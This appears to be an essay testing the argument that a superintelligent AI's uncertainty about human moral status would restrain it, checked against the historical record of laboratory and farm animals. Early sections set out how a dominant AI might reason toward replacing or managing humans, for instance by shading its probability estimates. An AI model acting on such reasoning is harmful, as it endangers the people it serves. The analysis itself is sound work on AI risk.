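# How humans treat animals of uncertain moral status, and what it suggests about how AI would treat humans

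## The argument, and how the animal record can test it

Humans control the lives of many other animals. They breed, confine, experiment on, protect and eat them, and the animals cannot punish them for it. People are unsure or disagree about whether many of these animals are sentient, meaning that they have feelings that are good or bad for them, such as pleasure or pain. The same goes for whether they have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake, so that harming them is wrong or at least bad. Biologists still argue over whether crabs feel pain. Few people doubt that pigs do, but people disagree about whether killing them for food is wrong.

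How humans behave under such doubts interests people who study artificial intelligence, because humans may one day be the weaker party themselves. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, might be able to do as it liked with humanity. Some people hope that it would hold back because it could not be sure that humans don't matter. In steps, the argument goes like this:

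1. A superintelligence is a dominant agent: it can do as it likes to humans without fear of retaliation.
2. It cares about doing right, enough to give something up for it.
3. It is unsure whether humans have moral status.
4. If humans do have moral status, destroying them would be a grave wrong that nothing could undo. If they don't, sparing them would waste some land, energy and matter.
5. So it spares them.

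*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), an open letter to future AIs by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and colleagues, makes a closely related argument. It asks the AI to consider that there may be a "universal morality" it has not yet discovered that might forbid exterminating humans. It adds that the AI will learn much more than it knows now, so it should keep its options open, and that keeping humans around would take very few of its resources. Most of the letter, though, addresses an AI that has no feelings about humans either way and appeals to its self-interest, suggesting that the situation might be a trap or a simulation, or that aliens might be watching. Only a small part of the letter depends on step 2.

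Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, makes the moral argument more directly. He lists eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. One is that it is better to protect beings whose sentience is low or unknown than to risk making them suffer. He rates his confidence in this principle "high" and cites Britain's 2022 sentience law, which covers lobsters and octopuses, as an example of humans already applying it. He also gives a "high" rating to a principle that works against it, that a superintelligence will put its own needs above those of less sentient species. Van Belle calls these ratings subjective and says that no empirical evidence supports the list. Human treatment of animals is about the closest thing to such evidence that exists.

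The animal record can test the move from step 4 to step 5, where an agent that cares somewhat, admits its doubt and sees the stakes is supposed to hold back. Humans have been in that position many times. The record cannot show whether a superintelligence would care about doing right at all. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) sets out how much one must assume to be confident that it would: that moral claims can be true or false, that reasoning can discover which are true, and that the true ones turn out to be good for humans when AIs apply them.

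### Factual doubt and moral doubt

"Unsure whether humans matter" can mean two things. Factual doubt is about what a being is like, for example whether a crab feels anything when a cook drops it into boiling water. Moral doubt, usually called moral uncertainty, is about what matters, for example whether it is wrong to painlessly kill an animal known to feel pain. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems could have lives that go well or badly, illustrates the difference with a thought experiment called Possible Person. The person acting in it has no basic doubt about what is permissible but is unsure whether the act harms anyone whose life can go well or badly.

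An AI with factual doubt about humans would be unsure whether any feeling accompanies their sounds and movements. If its doubt were moral, it would know that humans suffer but be unsure whether that gave it a reason to stop causing the suffering.

The difference matters for testing the argument because evidence can reduce factual doubt, while no experiment on nerves or behaviour will settle moral doubt in the same way. If people fail to treat an animal decently because they doubt that it is sentient, their treatment of it should improve as the evidence for sentience builds up, and researchers can check whether it has.

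Moral doubt can also count against the weaker party. Miller and colleagues mention only the chance that an undiscovered morality would protect humans, but it might do the opposite. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses a possibility raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only the total balance of pleasure over pain, and that a superintelligence would discover this and act on it. Building one would then doom humanity, presumably because human bodies are a poor use of matter for producing pleasure. So an agent with moral doubts has to weigh the chance that sparing humans is a mistake. I don't expect the two chances to cancel out, but we would need some reason to give more weight to the chance that morality protects humans before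 concluding that an AI's doubt would keep them safe.

### The arithmetic of holding back

Choices with uncertain results can be compared by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a dominant agent thinks there is a 10% chance that some being counts morally. Using the being does 100 units of harm if it counts, and brings a gain of 5 whether or not it does. The expected harm is 0.10 × 100 = 10, twice the gain, so the agent should leave the being alone even though it thinks the being probably doesn't count.

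In general, the agent should abstain from using a being if p × H is greater than G, where p is the probability that the being matters morally, H is the harm if it does, and G is the gain from using it. This rule doesn't require abstaining if p is low enough, H is small enough, or G is large enough.

The agent can lower the probability. Any value below 5% is enough, since 0.05 × 100 = 5. The agent might find real evidence that the being feels nothing, or it might just demand a higher standard of proof than it does elsewhere.

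The agent can lower the weight of the harm to below 50 by granting that the being may count but deciding that it counts for less, for example because it is less intelligent or because its death would be painless.

Or it can raise the value of the gain above 10. The gain need not be selfish. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), which deals with how humans should treat AIs, notes that protecting a being that turns out not to be sentient also has a moral downside, because the resources could have gone to sentient ones and limits on progress could deprive many others of its benefits. A superintelligence could make the same point about humans on a much larger scale. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes future beings that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do, and warns that an AI trained to maximise wellbeing might see replacing humans with them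 as a substantial improvement.

The agent doesn't have to change any one number much to justify going ahead. If it puts the probability at 7%, the harm at 80 and the gain at 6, the expected harm is 5.6, which is less than the gain, so it goes ahead. Each of those adjustments would look reasonable by itself. This makes the calculation vulnerable to motivated reasoning, which means reaching a belief because it is convenient, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a revision was honest.

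So far the sum leaves out the fact that destruction is permanent. Suppose the agent can wait, find out for certain whether the being counts, and then decide. Nine times in ten the being doesn't count and the agent takes the gain of 5, and one time in ten it does count and the agent leaves it alone. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, compared with −5 for going ahead now and 0 for abstaining forever. Even with a gain of 12, where going ahead now is worth 2, waiting is worth 10.8. This supports the hopeful argument, and it is what Miller and colleagues mean by option value.

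But this kind of restraint lasts only as long as the doubt, and in the example the agent eventually uses the being nine times in ten. A commenter on the letter, answering as an AI with a trivial goal, wrote that its "current uncertainty" would not save humans for long. (That AI was unsure whether humans were useful, not whether they mattered, but the logic is the same.) Delay can also cause a loss. With the gain at 12, waiting stops being better than going ahead once that loss exceeds 8.8. *Moral Extension Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a superintelligence which believed a much better world was possible might count any delay as a moral loss.

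One can reject this sort of arithmetic and still think that doubt calls for restraint. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, an emulated human brain whose moral interests are uncertain, and argues that putting her at risk of harm needs a justification, whether or not expected value should settle every decision. By comparison, it says, the public would never allow airlines or drink makers to impose risks that high on their customers. The philosopher Jonathan Birch likewise calls it reckless to ignore the possibility of sentience once there is enough evidence for it. An agent that thinks this way is harder to persuade with the promise of a larger gain, but it can still decide that the risk is too small to need justifying.

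### Gorillas, chickens and shepherds

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the comparison between animals and humans its best-known name, the "gorilla problem". In *Human Compatible* (2019), he observes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future "beyond that which we deign to allow" (quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*). The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Russell was still using the term in late 2025, in an interview for The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*.

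His conclusion is about power. Few people doubt that gorillas are sentient, but their future still depends on human decisions. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that a highly capable machine pursuing a fixed, badly specified objective is enough to cause catastrophe. Russell's remedy is to make the machine unsure what its true objective is, which would make it more deferential and easier to control. Such a machine need not doubt whether humans matter, so evidence that moral doubt has only a weak effect would not count against his proposal.

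The historian Yuval Noah Harari is more interested in how the powerful treat the weak. In a passage collected by the quotation site Quotewise, he advises anyone who wants to know how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary humans to start with how humans treat animals. He grants that the analogy is imperfect but calls it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine". In a page of his book *Homo Deus* (2016), quoted in the blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017), he also suggests that people have grown interested in the fate of "so-called lower life forms" perhaps because they are about to become one, and asks whether humans should value superhuman programs above themselves. This is a different point, about consistency. If greater intelligence entitles humans to use animals, it is hard to see why it would not entitle a machine to use humans. Someone could accept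 that reasoning and still be unable to predict what a machine would do.

Reviewers mostly took Harari to be forecasting. The Financial Times' *Planet of the Apps* (2016) reduced the book to the question of whether computers will treat people tomorrow as people treat chickens today. A hostile review, spiked's *Homo Deus* (2016), attributed the forecast to Harari's veganism and described him as certain that humanity's successor would treat humans as humans have treated animals. But Harari hedges the analogy, so he doesn't sound certain, and his diet has no bearing on whether he is right. It is fair to object, though, that how humans behave can predict how machines will behave only if we also assume that the machines will resemble humans in the relevant ways.

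Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), three researchers at IBM, have proposed making that resemblance part of a test. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* describes a "Shepherd Test" that scores an AI from 0 to 1 on how far it uses weaker agents for its own ends, how far it controls them, how much it cares for them without direct benefit to itself, and how strongly it puts its own survival first. To pass, an AI must score well above 0.5 on use, control and self-preservation, and within a middle band on care. A person who loves their dog and runs a broiler farm would score well. The researchers also write that an AI that passed would see the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it, but the formula does not require this. The proposal is conceptual and has no experimental results, so it shows how natural the comparison has become but gives no evidence about AI behaviour.

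The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) offers a gentler picture in *Humble Superintelligence*. He thinks people could design a superintelligence to be humble about its own opinions, slow to disrupt things and unwilling to act alone. One version, which he models on ancient Daoism, might view humans "much as a nature lover views wild animals", valuing their way of life and letting it run its sometimes painful course. A commenter called this stance believable and dangerous, since it would give the AI almost unlimited licence to experiment on humans or "manage" them. Schwitzgebel and the commenter could both be right, since humans have left some wild animals alone out of respect and have culled, tagged and relocated others, also out of a love of nature. Schwitzgebel's AI holds back because its designers made it humble and cautious, and he doesn't expect doubt alone to restrain it.

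An AI might also hold the animal record against humans. This connects with the mathematician I. J. Good's rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. In *Epistle to the Successor*, a revision of the letter by Miller and colleagues, Chakrabarti (2025) concedes that an AI could reasonably bring up how humans have treated weaker forms of life. He replies that humanity is a work in progress and that many people, living and dead, have opposed practices such as factory farming, but he calls this reply inadequate.

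### Five questions for every case

A change in the dominant agent's behavior counts as restraint only if the agent makes it for the weaker party's sake and gives something up by doing so. Five questions help establish whether doubt about the weaker party's moral status led to restraint, and how much.

1. Was the doubt admitted? People who felt sure that an animal could not suffer tell us about the effects of confidence. The useful cases are those in which scientists, officials or the users of the animals granted that it might count.
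2. What did restraint cost? This is the gain in the arithmetic above. A ban on something that nobody was doing costs nothing and tests very little.
3. How much did treatment change? A law can recognise an animal as sentient without altering a single day of its life. Survival is a poor measure too, since chickens are in no danger of extinction. One commenter on the letter to future AIs had the same worry about humans, that an AI might keep them alive without giving them lives worth living.
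4. Who pressed for it? If campaigners or voters with no money at stake forced a change on an unwilling industry, then doubt worked through those outsiders. A superintelligence might not have any.
5. Did it last when the cost rose? Many people will be careful when care is cheap. The hopeful argument needs a restraint that holds when there is a lot to gain from dropping it.

The answers can refute the general claim that doubt reliably restrains a dominant agent that cares about doing right. Because the claim is that doubt does this reliably, a few clear cases in which people admitted the doubt, understood the stakes, had the means to stop and still carried on would be enough to refute it. A defender could reply that those people didn't care enough, or that appetite and habit overrode their doubt in a way that wouldn't happen in a machine. That may be so, but then human safety would depend on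 a superintelligence having stronger concern or weaker appetites, and the defender would need to give some reason, beyond its uncertainty about humans, to expect that it would.

The animal record is a poor basis for predicting what an AI will do, whether it shows kindness or cruelty. Humans are a single species, and the cases involve many of the same people, markets and legal systems, so half a dozen cases are far from half a dozen independent trials. A superintelligence could also be more scrupulous than any human who ever lived, or have no scruples at all, and its costs and knowledge could be unlike anything in the history of farming or science. But where people did hold back, we can usually find out what led them to, such as new evidence, outside pressure or a cheap substitute, and then ask whether a superintelligence deciding about humans would face anything similar.

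## Animals in laboratories, from Descartes to the retirement of chimpanzees

### Animals as machines

Physicians have cut open live animals since antiquity to see how bodies work. The modern argument about what the animals feel starts with the French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650), who held that an animal's body is a machine whose nerves, muscles and internal fluids can produce everything the animal does without any thought. Philosophers call this the doctrine of the animal-machine. Descartes held that human bodies are machines too, but that each human also has an immaterial and immortal mind.

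In a letter of February 1649, included in his *Correspondence*, Descartes defended his doctrine that animals don't think to the English philosopher Henry More. He conceded that nobody can prove this, "since the human mind doesn't reach into their hearts", so he asked what is most probable. In favor of animal thought, he wrote that animals have eyes, ears and tongues like ours and so probably have sensations like ours. Against it, he argued that worms and caterpillars are more likely to move like machines than to have immortal souls, that human bodies thrash about in convulsions without the mind directing them, and that nature should be able to build better automata than craftsmen can. His main argument was that no animal has ever used real speech, which he considered the only certain sign of thought. More objected that babies don't speak either. Descartes replied that babies have the same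 nature as adults, whereas animals never develop far enough to show a certain sign of thought.

Descartes admitted doubt about whether animals think, but he required proof that they do and accepted only one kind. He told More that his view was kind to human beings because it cleared them "from even a suspicion of crime when they eat or kill animals". He had other grounds for the view, in physics and theology, so the remark doesn't show that his reasoning was motivated. But in defending the view he considered only how likely it is that animals think, and not how bad things would be for them if he were wrong.

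Scholars disagree about whether Descartes thought animals feel nothing. Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, accepts that Descartes took animals to be machines without thought, language or self-consciousness, but finds no evidence that he took them to be "totally without feeling". Descartes wrote to More that he didn't deny animals sensation, and he told another correspondent that a magpie trained to greet its mistress is expressing its hope of a titbit. But Cottingham admits that Descartes divided the world into minds and matter and gave animals no minds, so an animal's hunger could be nothing more than muscles contracting. He concludes that Descartes was muddled. Other scholars think Descartes was consistent, and that by an animal's "sensation" he meant only a physical process in its organs. The wording of the letter to More favours this reading, since it grants animals sensation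 only "in so far as that depends on a part of the body". *Descartes' nameless bitch*, a paper on seventeenth-century vivisection, also concludes that his doctrine left animals unable to feel pain.

Descartes's follower Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest, left much less room for dispute. In *The Search after Truth* (1674–75) he wrote that animals "eat without pleasure, cry without pain". One of his arguments was that pain is a punishment for sin, so a just God would not inflict it on animals, which have never sinned. If animals did feel pain, something terrible was happening to them all the time. Under the arithmetic in the previous section, a harm that large is a reason for more care, but Malebranche took it as a reason to put the probability of animal pain at zero.

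Some experimenters used the doctrine to defend vivisection, the cutting up of live animals. Animals Voice's *Animal Nations*, an advocacy page, quotes Nicolas Fontaine's account of Descartes's followers at Port-Royal, a religious community near Paris. They beat dogs "with perfect indifference", mocked anyone who pitied the dogs, and compared the animals' cries to the noise of a little mechanical spring. They also nailed dogs to boards by the paws and cut them open to watch the blood circulate. Fontaine wrote decades later, so some details may be wrong.

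Vivisection didn't depend on the doctrine, though. In 1664 the English scientist Robert Hooke opened the chest of a live dog and kept it breathing with a pair of bellows. He wrote to his colleague Robert Boyle that the creature's torture made him very reluctant to do it again. Three years later he repeated the experiment in front of the Royal Society.

### Bentham's reply and the Act of 1876

In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham rejected speech and reason as tests of moral status. He wrote that a grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a month-old baby. The question for him was not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?" More had also cited babies, to question whether silence proves a lack of thought. Bentham's argument was more about morality than about animals,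 because he held that thought was not what mattered.

Bentham's footnote offers animals less protection than people often suppose. In it he allows killing them for food, because they don't dread their future and a butcher may kill them faster than nature would. In an 1825 letter to the *Morning Chronicle*, he wrote that he had no objection to painful medical experiments on dogs if they had a definite purpose useful to mankind and a fair prospect of achieving it. He had no doubt that dogs could suffer, but he thought the gain could be large enough to justify their suffering.

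Parliament struck a similar bargain half a century later. In 1875 the physiologist Emanuel Klein told a Royal Commission on vivisection that he had no regard at all for the sufferings of the animals he used. The Cruelty to Animals Act of 1876 required anyone doing a painful experiment on a live vertebrate to have a licence from the Home Secretary. The experiment had to aim at new knowledge that would advance physiology, save or prolong life, or relieve suffering. The experimenter had to keep the animal under an anaesthetic strong enough to stop it feeling pain, and kill it before it woke if it was seriously injured or would probably suffer after waking. Curare, a drug that paralyses an animal without dulling its pain, didn't count as an anaesthetic.

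Scientists could get round most of these rules with certificates from senior colleagues. One certificate allowed experiments without anaesthetic if an anaesthetic would defeat the experiment's purpose. Another allowed the animal to wake up from the anaesthetic. Cats, dogs, horses, donkeys and mules had extra protection, which reflects Victorian affection for them more than any theory of which animals suffer most. The Act excluded invertebrates in a single sentence.

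The Act changed how British scientists treated animals and gave the animals a presumption that they feel pain, which Descartes had denied them. But the number of licensed experiments in Britain grew from a few hundred a year in the late 1870s to more than five million a year in the early 1970s. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, which replaced the earlier Act, requires officials to weigh the likely harm to the animals against the likely benefit. It now covers octopuses and their relatives, but not decapods.

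### Rats, mice and birds under American law

The American equivalent, the Animal Welfare Act, dates from 1966. It first covered dogs, cats, primates, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits. In 1970 Congress extended it to other warm-blooded animals but let the Department of Agriculture decide which ones, and the department left out rats, mice and birds bred for research. In 2000 the department agreed to regulate these animals too, to settle a lawsuit brought by campaigners. Research organisations objected to the expense and the paperwork. Congress blocked funding for the new rules, and in 2002 it wrote the exclusion into the statute. Senator Jesse Helms, who proposed the amendment, argued, perhaps correctly, that a mouse was better off in a clean laboratory than inside a snake, which assumes that a mouse can be better or worse off.

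Government veterinarians make unannounced visits to laboratories that use hamsters or dogs, and they investigate complaints from whistleblowers. The department publishes the inspection reports and the number of animals used. Because rats and mice are excluded, none of this applies to them. They have some protection, because laboratories with federal grants must follow the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, and many laboratories volunteer for checks by a private accrediting body. But *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories* points out that entire businesses and colleges fall outside all of these systems.

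Nobody knows how many rats and mice American laboratories use. Larry Carbone, a laboratory-animal veterinarian, estimated 111.5 million a year in *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories by extrapolation* (2021). He asked the 30 institutions with the most NIH funding for the rodent counts they had given their accreditor, and 16 supplied figures. Those 16 had used about 5.56 million rats and mice in a year, compared with 39,024 mammals of the kinds the Animal Welfare Act covers, so rodents made up 99.3% of the total. Carbone assumed the same ratio held nationwide, where laboratories had reported 780,070 covered mammals. If rodents undergo painful procedures as often as covered animals do, about 44.5 million a year are used in experiments that could cause pain or distress, about 8 million of them without drugs to relieve it.

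The estimate is very sensitive to that percentage. Raising it from 99.3% to 99.6% increases the total from about 111 million to 195 million. Lowering it to 97.3%, the bottom of Carbone's range, gives about 28 million by my arithmetic rather than the 21 million he prints.

There is also good reason to think the ratio is too high for the country as a whole, because the sixteen institutions are big research universities, which work mostly with mice, while the companies that test drugs for safety use more dogs, monkeys and rabbits. Carbone reports that in Germany rodents make up 97.9% of the animals in basic research but only 76.3% in regulatory testing and routine production. The sixteen accounted for 5% of the covered mammals nationwide, so the national estimate depends almost entirely on whether the other 95% came from similar institutions. The sixteen also received about 22% of NIH research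 funding, and scaling by that share instead suggests something like 25 million rodents in NIH-funded laboratories, not counting industry. Carbone's count also includes breeding animals and mice killed because they had the wrong genes, which some people would not call "used".

Other estimates are much lower. *Fracture Healing Research* gives 11 to 23 million for all laboratory animals in the United States. Carbone answers that the low end can't be right, because his sixteen institutions would then hold about half the country's rodents. He adds that some institutions probably undercount, since they count three mice per cage when about ten pass through each cage in a year. The true figure is probably in the tens of millions, though 111.5 million is possible.

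Even by the lowest estimates, rats and mice are the great majority of mammals in American laboratories. Scientific doubt no longer explains their exclusion from regulation, and Carbone writes that nobody now disputes that rodents can feel significant pain and distress. Congress responded to the prospect of regulation by making the exclusion permanent.

### The retirement of chimpanzees

Chimpanzees fared very differently under the same legal system. The NIH bred them in the 1980s, largely for AIDS research, and stopped in 1995. In 2010 it planned to move the chimpanzees at a facility in Alamogordo, New Mexico, which did no invasive research, to a laboratory in Texas, where they could be used in experiments again. The move would save $2 million a year. Activists, primate experts and New Mexico's governor objected, and three senators asked the National Academies, which advise the government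 on science, to determine whether chimpanzees were still necessary for research.

When the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council published *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* in 2011, American facilities held 937 chimpanzees for research, and the government supported 612 of them. Only 53 of the more than 94,000 projects that the NIH was sponsoring involved chimpanzees. The report's committee hadn't been instructed to consider ethics, but it insisted that nobody could judge whether the research was necessary without doing so. It wrote that chimpanzees' genetic closeness to humans made them uniquely valuable for some research and also demanded "a greater justification" for using them.

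The committee recommended that the NIH allow biomedical research on chimpanzees only if it met three criteria:

1. No other suitable model exists, including cell cultures and other animals.
2. Researchers could not ethically do the work on humans.
3. Doing without chimpanzees would significantly slow or prevent important advances against life-threatening or debilitating conditions.

Studies of chimpanzee behaviour or genes had to offer insight that researchers couldn't get any other way, use only animals that went along with the procedure, and minimise pain and distress. In both kinds of research, the chimpanzees had to live in surroundings that suited their natural behaviour.

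The committee found that most current biomedical use of chimpanzees was unnecessary by these standards. It made a possible exception for a few antibody treatments already in development, and split evenly over whether scientists needed them to develop a vaccine against hepatitis C. It also allowed for future use if a new disease appeared that other methods couldn't deal with.

The committee required researchers to prove that they couldn't manage without the animal, whereas Descartes had put the burden on animals to prove that they could think. The NIH agreed with the committee. On the day the committee's report was published, Collins (2011) called chimpanzees "our closest relatives in the animal kingdom" in *Statement by NIH Director Dr. Francis Collins*. The NIH immediately stopped funding new chimpanzee projects but let existing ones continue while advisers worked out how to apply the criteria.

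The agency announced its full decision in June 2013. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2013), more than 12,500 people had commented on the advisers' 28 recommendations. The NIH accepted that chimpanzees should be able to live in groups of at least seven. It turned down a minimum of 1,000 square feet of living space per animal, saying the figure needed more scientific review. It would retire about 310 of its chimpanzees and keep up to 50 for possible future research. *Fewer Chimpanzees Will Be Used in U.S. Research* (Than, 2013) reported that Collins gave both new technology and ethics as reasons.

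No biomedical project ever got approval to use the 50 chimpanzees in NIH's reserve. In June 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so research that could harm one required a permit, and NIH knew of nobody who had applied. That November NIH (2015) announced that it would end the reserve. Scientific American's *NIH to Retire All Research Chimpanzees* reported that the agency would also phase out funding for chimpanzees it supported but didn't own.

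### Likeness, need, cost or numbers

Officials gave likeness to humans as a reason for treating chimpanzees with special care, and it probably explains why so many people took up their cause. But it can't explain the timing, since chimpanzees were just as close to humans in the 1980s, when the NIH was breeding them for experiments because of that likeness. Likeness also does little to protect other primates. The announcement that ended chimpanzee research also said that research on other non-human primates would continue, and monkeys are far closer to humans than the rabbits and hamsters that the Animal Welfare Act covers.

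Hamsters, like rats and mice, are small rodents. They are no more similar to humans than rats are, yet government veterinarians inspect their cages. The obvious difference is that laboratories use far fewer hamsters.

Cost explains some of this, since the Department of Agriculture would have needed many more inspectors to cover every mouse laboratory in the country. It doesn't explain what happened to the chimpanzees as well, because the cheaper plan in 2010 made them available to experimenters again. The committee set cost aside. In 2013, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN, Collins denied that the agency's concern about spending reflected that year's federal budget cuts.

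The large number of rats and mice in laboratories made protecting them more expensive and gave more researchers a reason to oppose protection. On Carbone's estimate, laboratories used about 119,000 rats and mice a year for every chimpanzee they held. In principle, the number should make no difference to whether using them is justified. If each mouse has the same chance of mattering morally, and each experiment does the same harm and brings the same gain, then using a hundred million mice multiplies the expected harm and the gain equally. If anything, larger numbers should make the question more urgent.

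Scientific need fits the record best. Researchers had largely stopped needing chimpanzees by the time the NIH gave them up, but still needed mice and monkeys. The committee also made need an explicit condition, so a sufficiently useful experiment could go ahead. Need and numbers are hard to separate, since laboratories keep so many mice because mice are useful and cheap. But monkeys haven't fared noticeably better than hamsters, as they would have if likeness to humans had been decisive.

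The NIH still showed some restraint in retiring the chimpanzees. Half the committee thought chimpanzees might be necessary for a hepatitis C vaccine, and the NIH gave up that option and its reserve of chimpanzees for new diseases, partly for the animals' sake. It also took on the care of hundreds of animals that can live for decades. This was a sacrifice, but a small one, and other animals bore some of it, because the alternatives that made chimpanzees unnecessary included genetically modified mice and other primates.

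Doubt about sentience played little part in these decisions. By 2011 everyone in the debate accepted that chimpanzees could suffer, and the people who excluded mice from the Act didn't have to deny that mice could too. People still had moral doubts about how much an animal's suffering counts against a chance of curing a disease, and they seem to have settled them by how useful the species was.

### Policy in late 2026

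American officials have recently been moving away from animal experiments more generally. A 2022 law recognised methods that don't use animals as a possible basis for starting drug trials in people, and in 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, published a plan to reduce animal testing. RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reported a year later that the plan was having an effect, but that its supporters still had to expand it and align other countries' rules with it.

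On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule replacing "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations, to make clear that companies may use human cells, computer models or organs-on-chips (small devices that mimic human organs) where these are suitable. The rule doesn't prohibit animal studies or lower the standard of evidence. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that the newer methods "may better predict how medicines will actually affect people". Animals may benefit a great deal, but the change was made to get better medicines, so it isn't an example of humans holding back for the animals' sake.

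The NIH announced new spending on alternatives the same day, including more than $88 million for infrastructure. Two of its institutes now ask applicants to justify any use of animals in the public summary of their proposals, according to the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *Physicians Committee Applauds New Guidance on Animal Use From Two NIH Institutes*. In *Progress! Animal Testing Reduced Thanks to Federal Rule Changes*, a campaigner's account, Vázquez (2026) writes that the agency is closing its last in-house beagle laboratory and that federal efforts could spare hundreds of primates and more than a million horseshoe crabs a year from drug testing.

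It is hard to tell whether total animal use will fall. Rise for Animals complains in *NIH Is Investing in NAMs, But Will Animals Be Spared?* that without a count of the animals, nobody can know whether the new methods are replacing them or just adding to the research. Its *First Look* (2026), an analysis of the Department of Agriculture's 2025 figures, found that reported use had fallen overall while monkey use had risen. The Act that requires these figures still does not cover laboratory rats and mice.

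In November 2025, the British government published a strategy for replacing laboratory animals as alternatives become available. It aims to cut the use of dogs and primates in certain drug studies by at least 35% by 2030. The number of animals used to check batches of veterinary vaccine has already fallen by 41% since 2013 (Kettlewell, 2026). But overall numbers are still high, with more than a million animal experiments in Scotland alone since 2021 (Briggs, 2026).

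Campaigners continue to press for further reform. *Upper Tribunal says secrecy around UK animal experiments is unlawful* (Gibson, 2026) reports a ruling that could make it easier for outsiders to learn what happens in laboratories. In *Supporting Herbie's Law* (2025), Animal Free Research UK asks Parliament to phase out animal testing over ten years and to support scientists during the change. The proposed law is named after a beagle who was bred for a laboratory but went to live with a family.

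## Hens, pigs and fish after doubt about their sentience fell

Congress kept laboratory mice out of the Animal Welfare Act without anyone having to deny that mice feel pain. Farming is a much larger test of whether factual doubt is the main obstacle to treating animals well. If it were, hens and pigs should be treated well, because scientists have no active dispute about whether they are sentient. Scientists did doubt that fish are sentient, but that doubt has shrunk considerably since 2003, so we can check whether people have changed how they kill fish.

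### Sentient by treaty

Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in force since December 2009, obliges member states to "pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals" in farming and fisheries, because animals are sentient beings. They must also respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. Britain has left the Union, but the *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025), from Defra, the ministry in charge of farming, likewise describes animals as capable of "feeling pain, fear, pleasure and joy".

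Farmers around the world kill more than 80 billion birds and mammals a year for food. Most are chickens, and about 1.5 billion are pigs. British farms rear and slaughter around 1.1 billion meat chickens a year, according to Defra.

Intensive methods of farming hens and pigs spread after the Second World War, long after anyone had seriously defended the view that animals are unfeeling machines, so farmers didn't adopt them out of a belief that the animals felt nothing. In 1964 the British campaigner Ruth Harrison attacked these methods in *Animal Machines*, and the outcry led the government to set up a committee under the zoologist Francis Brambell. In 1965 the committee accepted that farm animals suffer. It recommended that every animal have at least enough room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs, but sixty years later sows in farrowing crates still can't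 turn round.

### Cages for hens

Hens have gained the most since then. In 1999 the EU decided to ban the barren battery cage, which gave each hen less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper, and farmers had until 2012 to comply. Many switched to "enriched" cages, which are somewhat larger and have a nest box, a perch and some litter. Defra concedes that hens in these cages still have little chance to run, flap their wings, dustbathe or forage.

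Enriched cages are now in decline too. In the late 2010s they held about half of the EU's laying hens. By 2023 the share had fallen to 39.2%, or 151.7 million birds (European Commission, 2025). The European Commission (2026) first put the 2025 share at 35.7%, using older data for several countries. The latest count is 34.5%, or 135.2 million hens (FarmingUK, *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*, 2026). In the United States, the cage-free share of the flock rose from about one hen in eight in 2016 to more than 40% in 2025.

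Most cage-free hens in Europe live in barns, where they can walk about but not go outdoors. Uncaged hens sometimes peck each other to death or break bones falling from perches. Still, tens of millions of birds can now do things a cage would prevent, and people are paying for it.

They aren't paying much. The Commission has drafted a law to end cages for hens. According to estimates in a leaked copy, reported by FarmingUK, it would raise production costs by about 0.3 euro cents per egg. A third of that is for ending the killing of about 330 million day-old male chicks a year, which leaves 0.2 cents for ending cages. If that figure is an average over all eggs, and a hen lays about 300 a year, ending cages would cost roughly €235 million a year, or about 50 cents per EU resident and €1.70 per caged hen. Farmers who have to replace their buildings could pay much more than the average.

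### The petition to end the cage age

Compassion in World Farming, a campaign group, launched the "End the Cage Age" petition in 2018. It asked the EU to end cages for hens, sows, calves, rabbits, ducks, geese and quail. More than 300 million farmed animals in the EU spend all or part of their lives in cages, according to Eurogroup for Animals figures quoted in *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (Økologisk Nu, 2026). Nearly 1.4 million people signed the petition. It was a European Citizens' Initiative, which obliges the European Commission to reply, and in June 2021 the Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023.

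The Commission missed the deadline, and in March 2024 the citizens behind the petition took it to court. The Commission argued that its timetable had been indicative, not binding. According to The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission*, it did not claim that more research was needed. This suggests that officials were not waiting for evidence about what caged hens feel.

On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken its duty by not publishing a new timetable for cage-free reform. Campaigners called this historic, but the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) points out that the Commission could also comply by announcing that it no longer intends to act, since the duty lasts only as long as that intention. The institute also worries that future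 Commissions will promise petitioners less to avoid the same duty.

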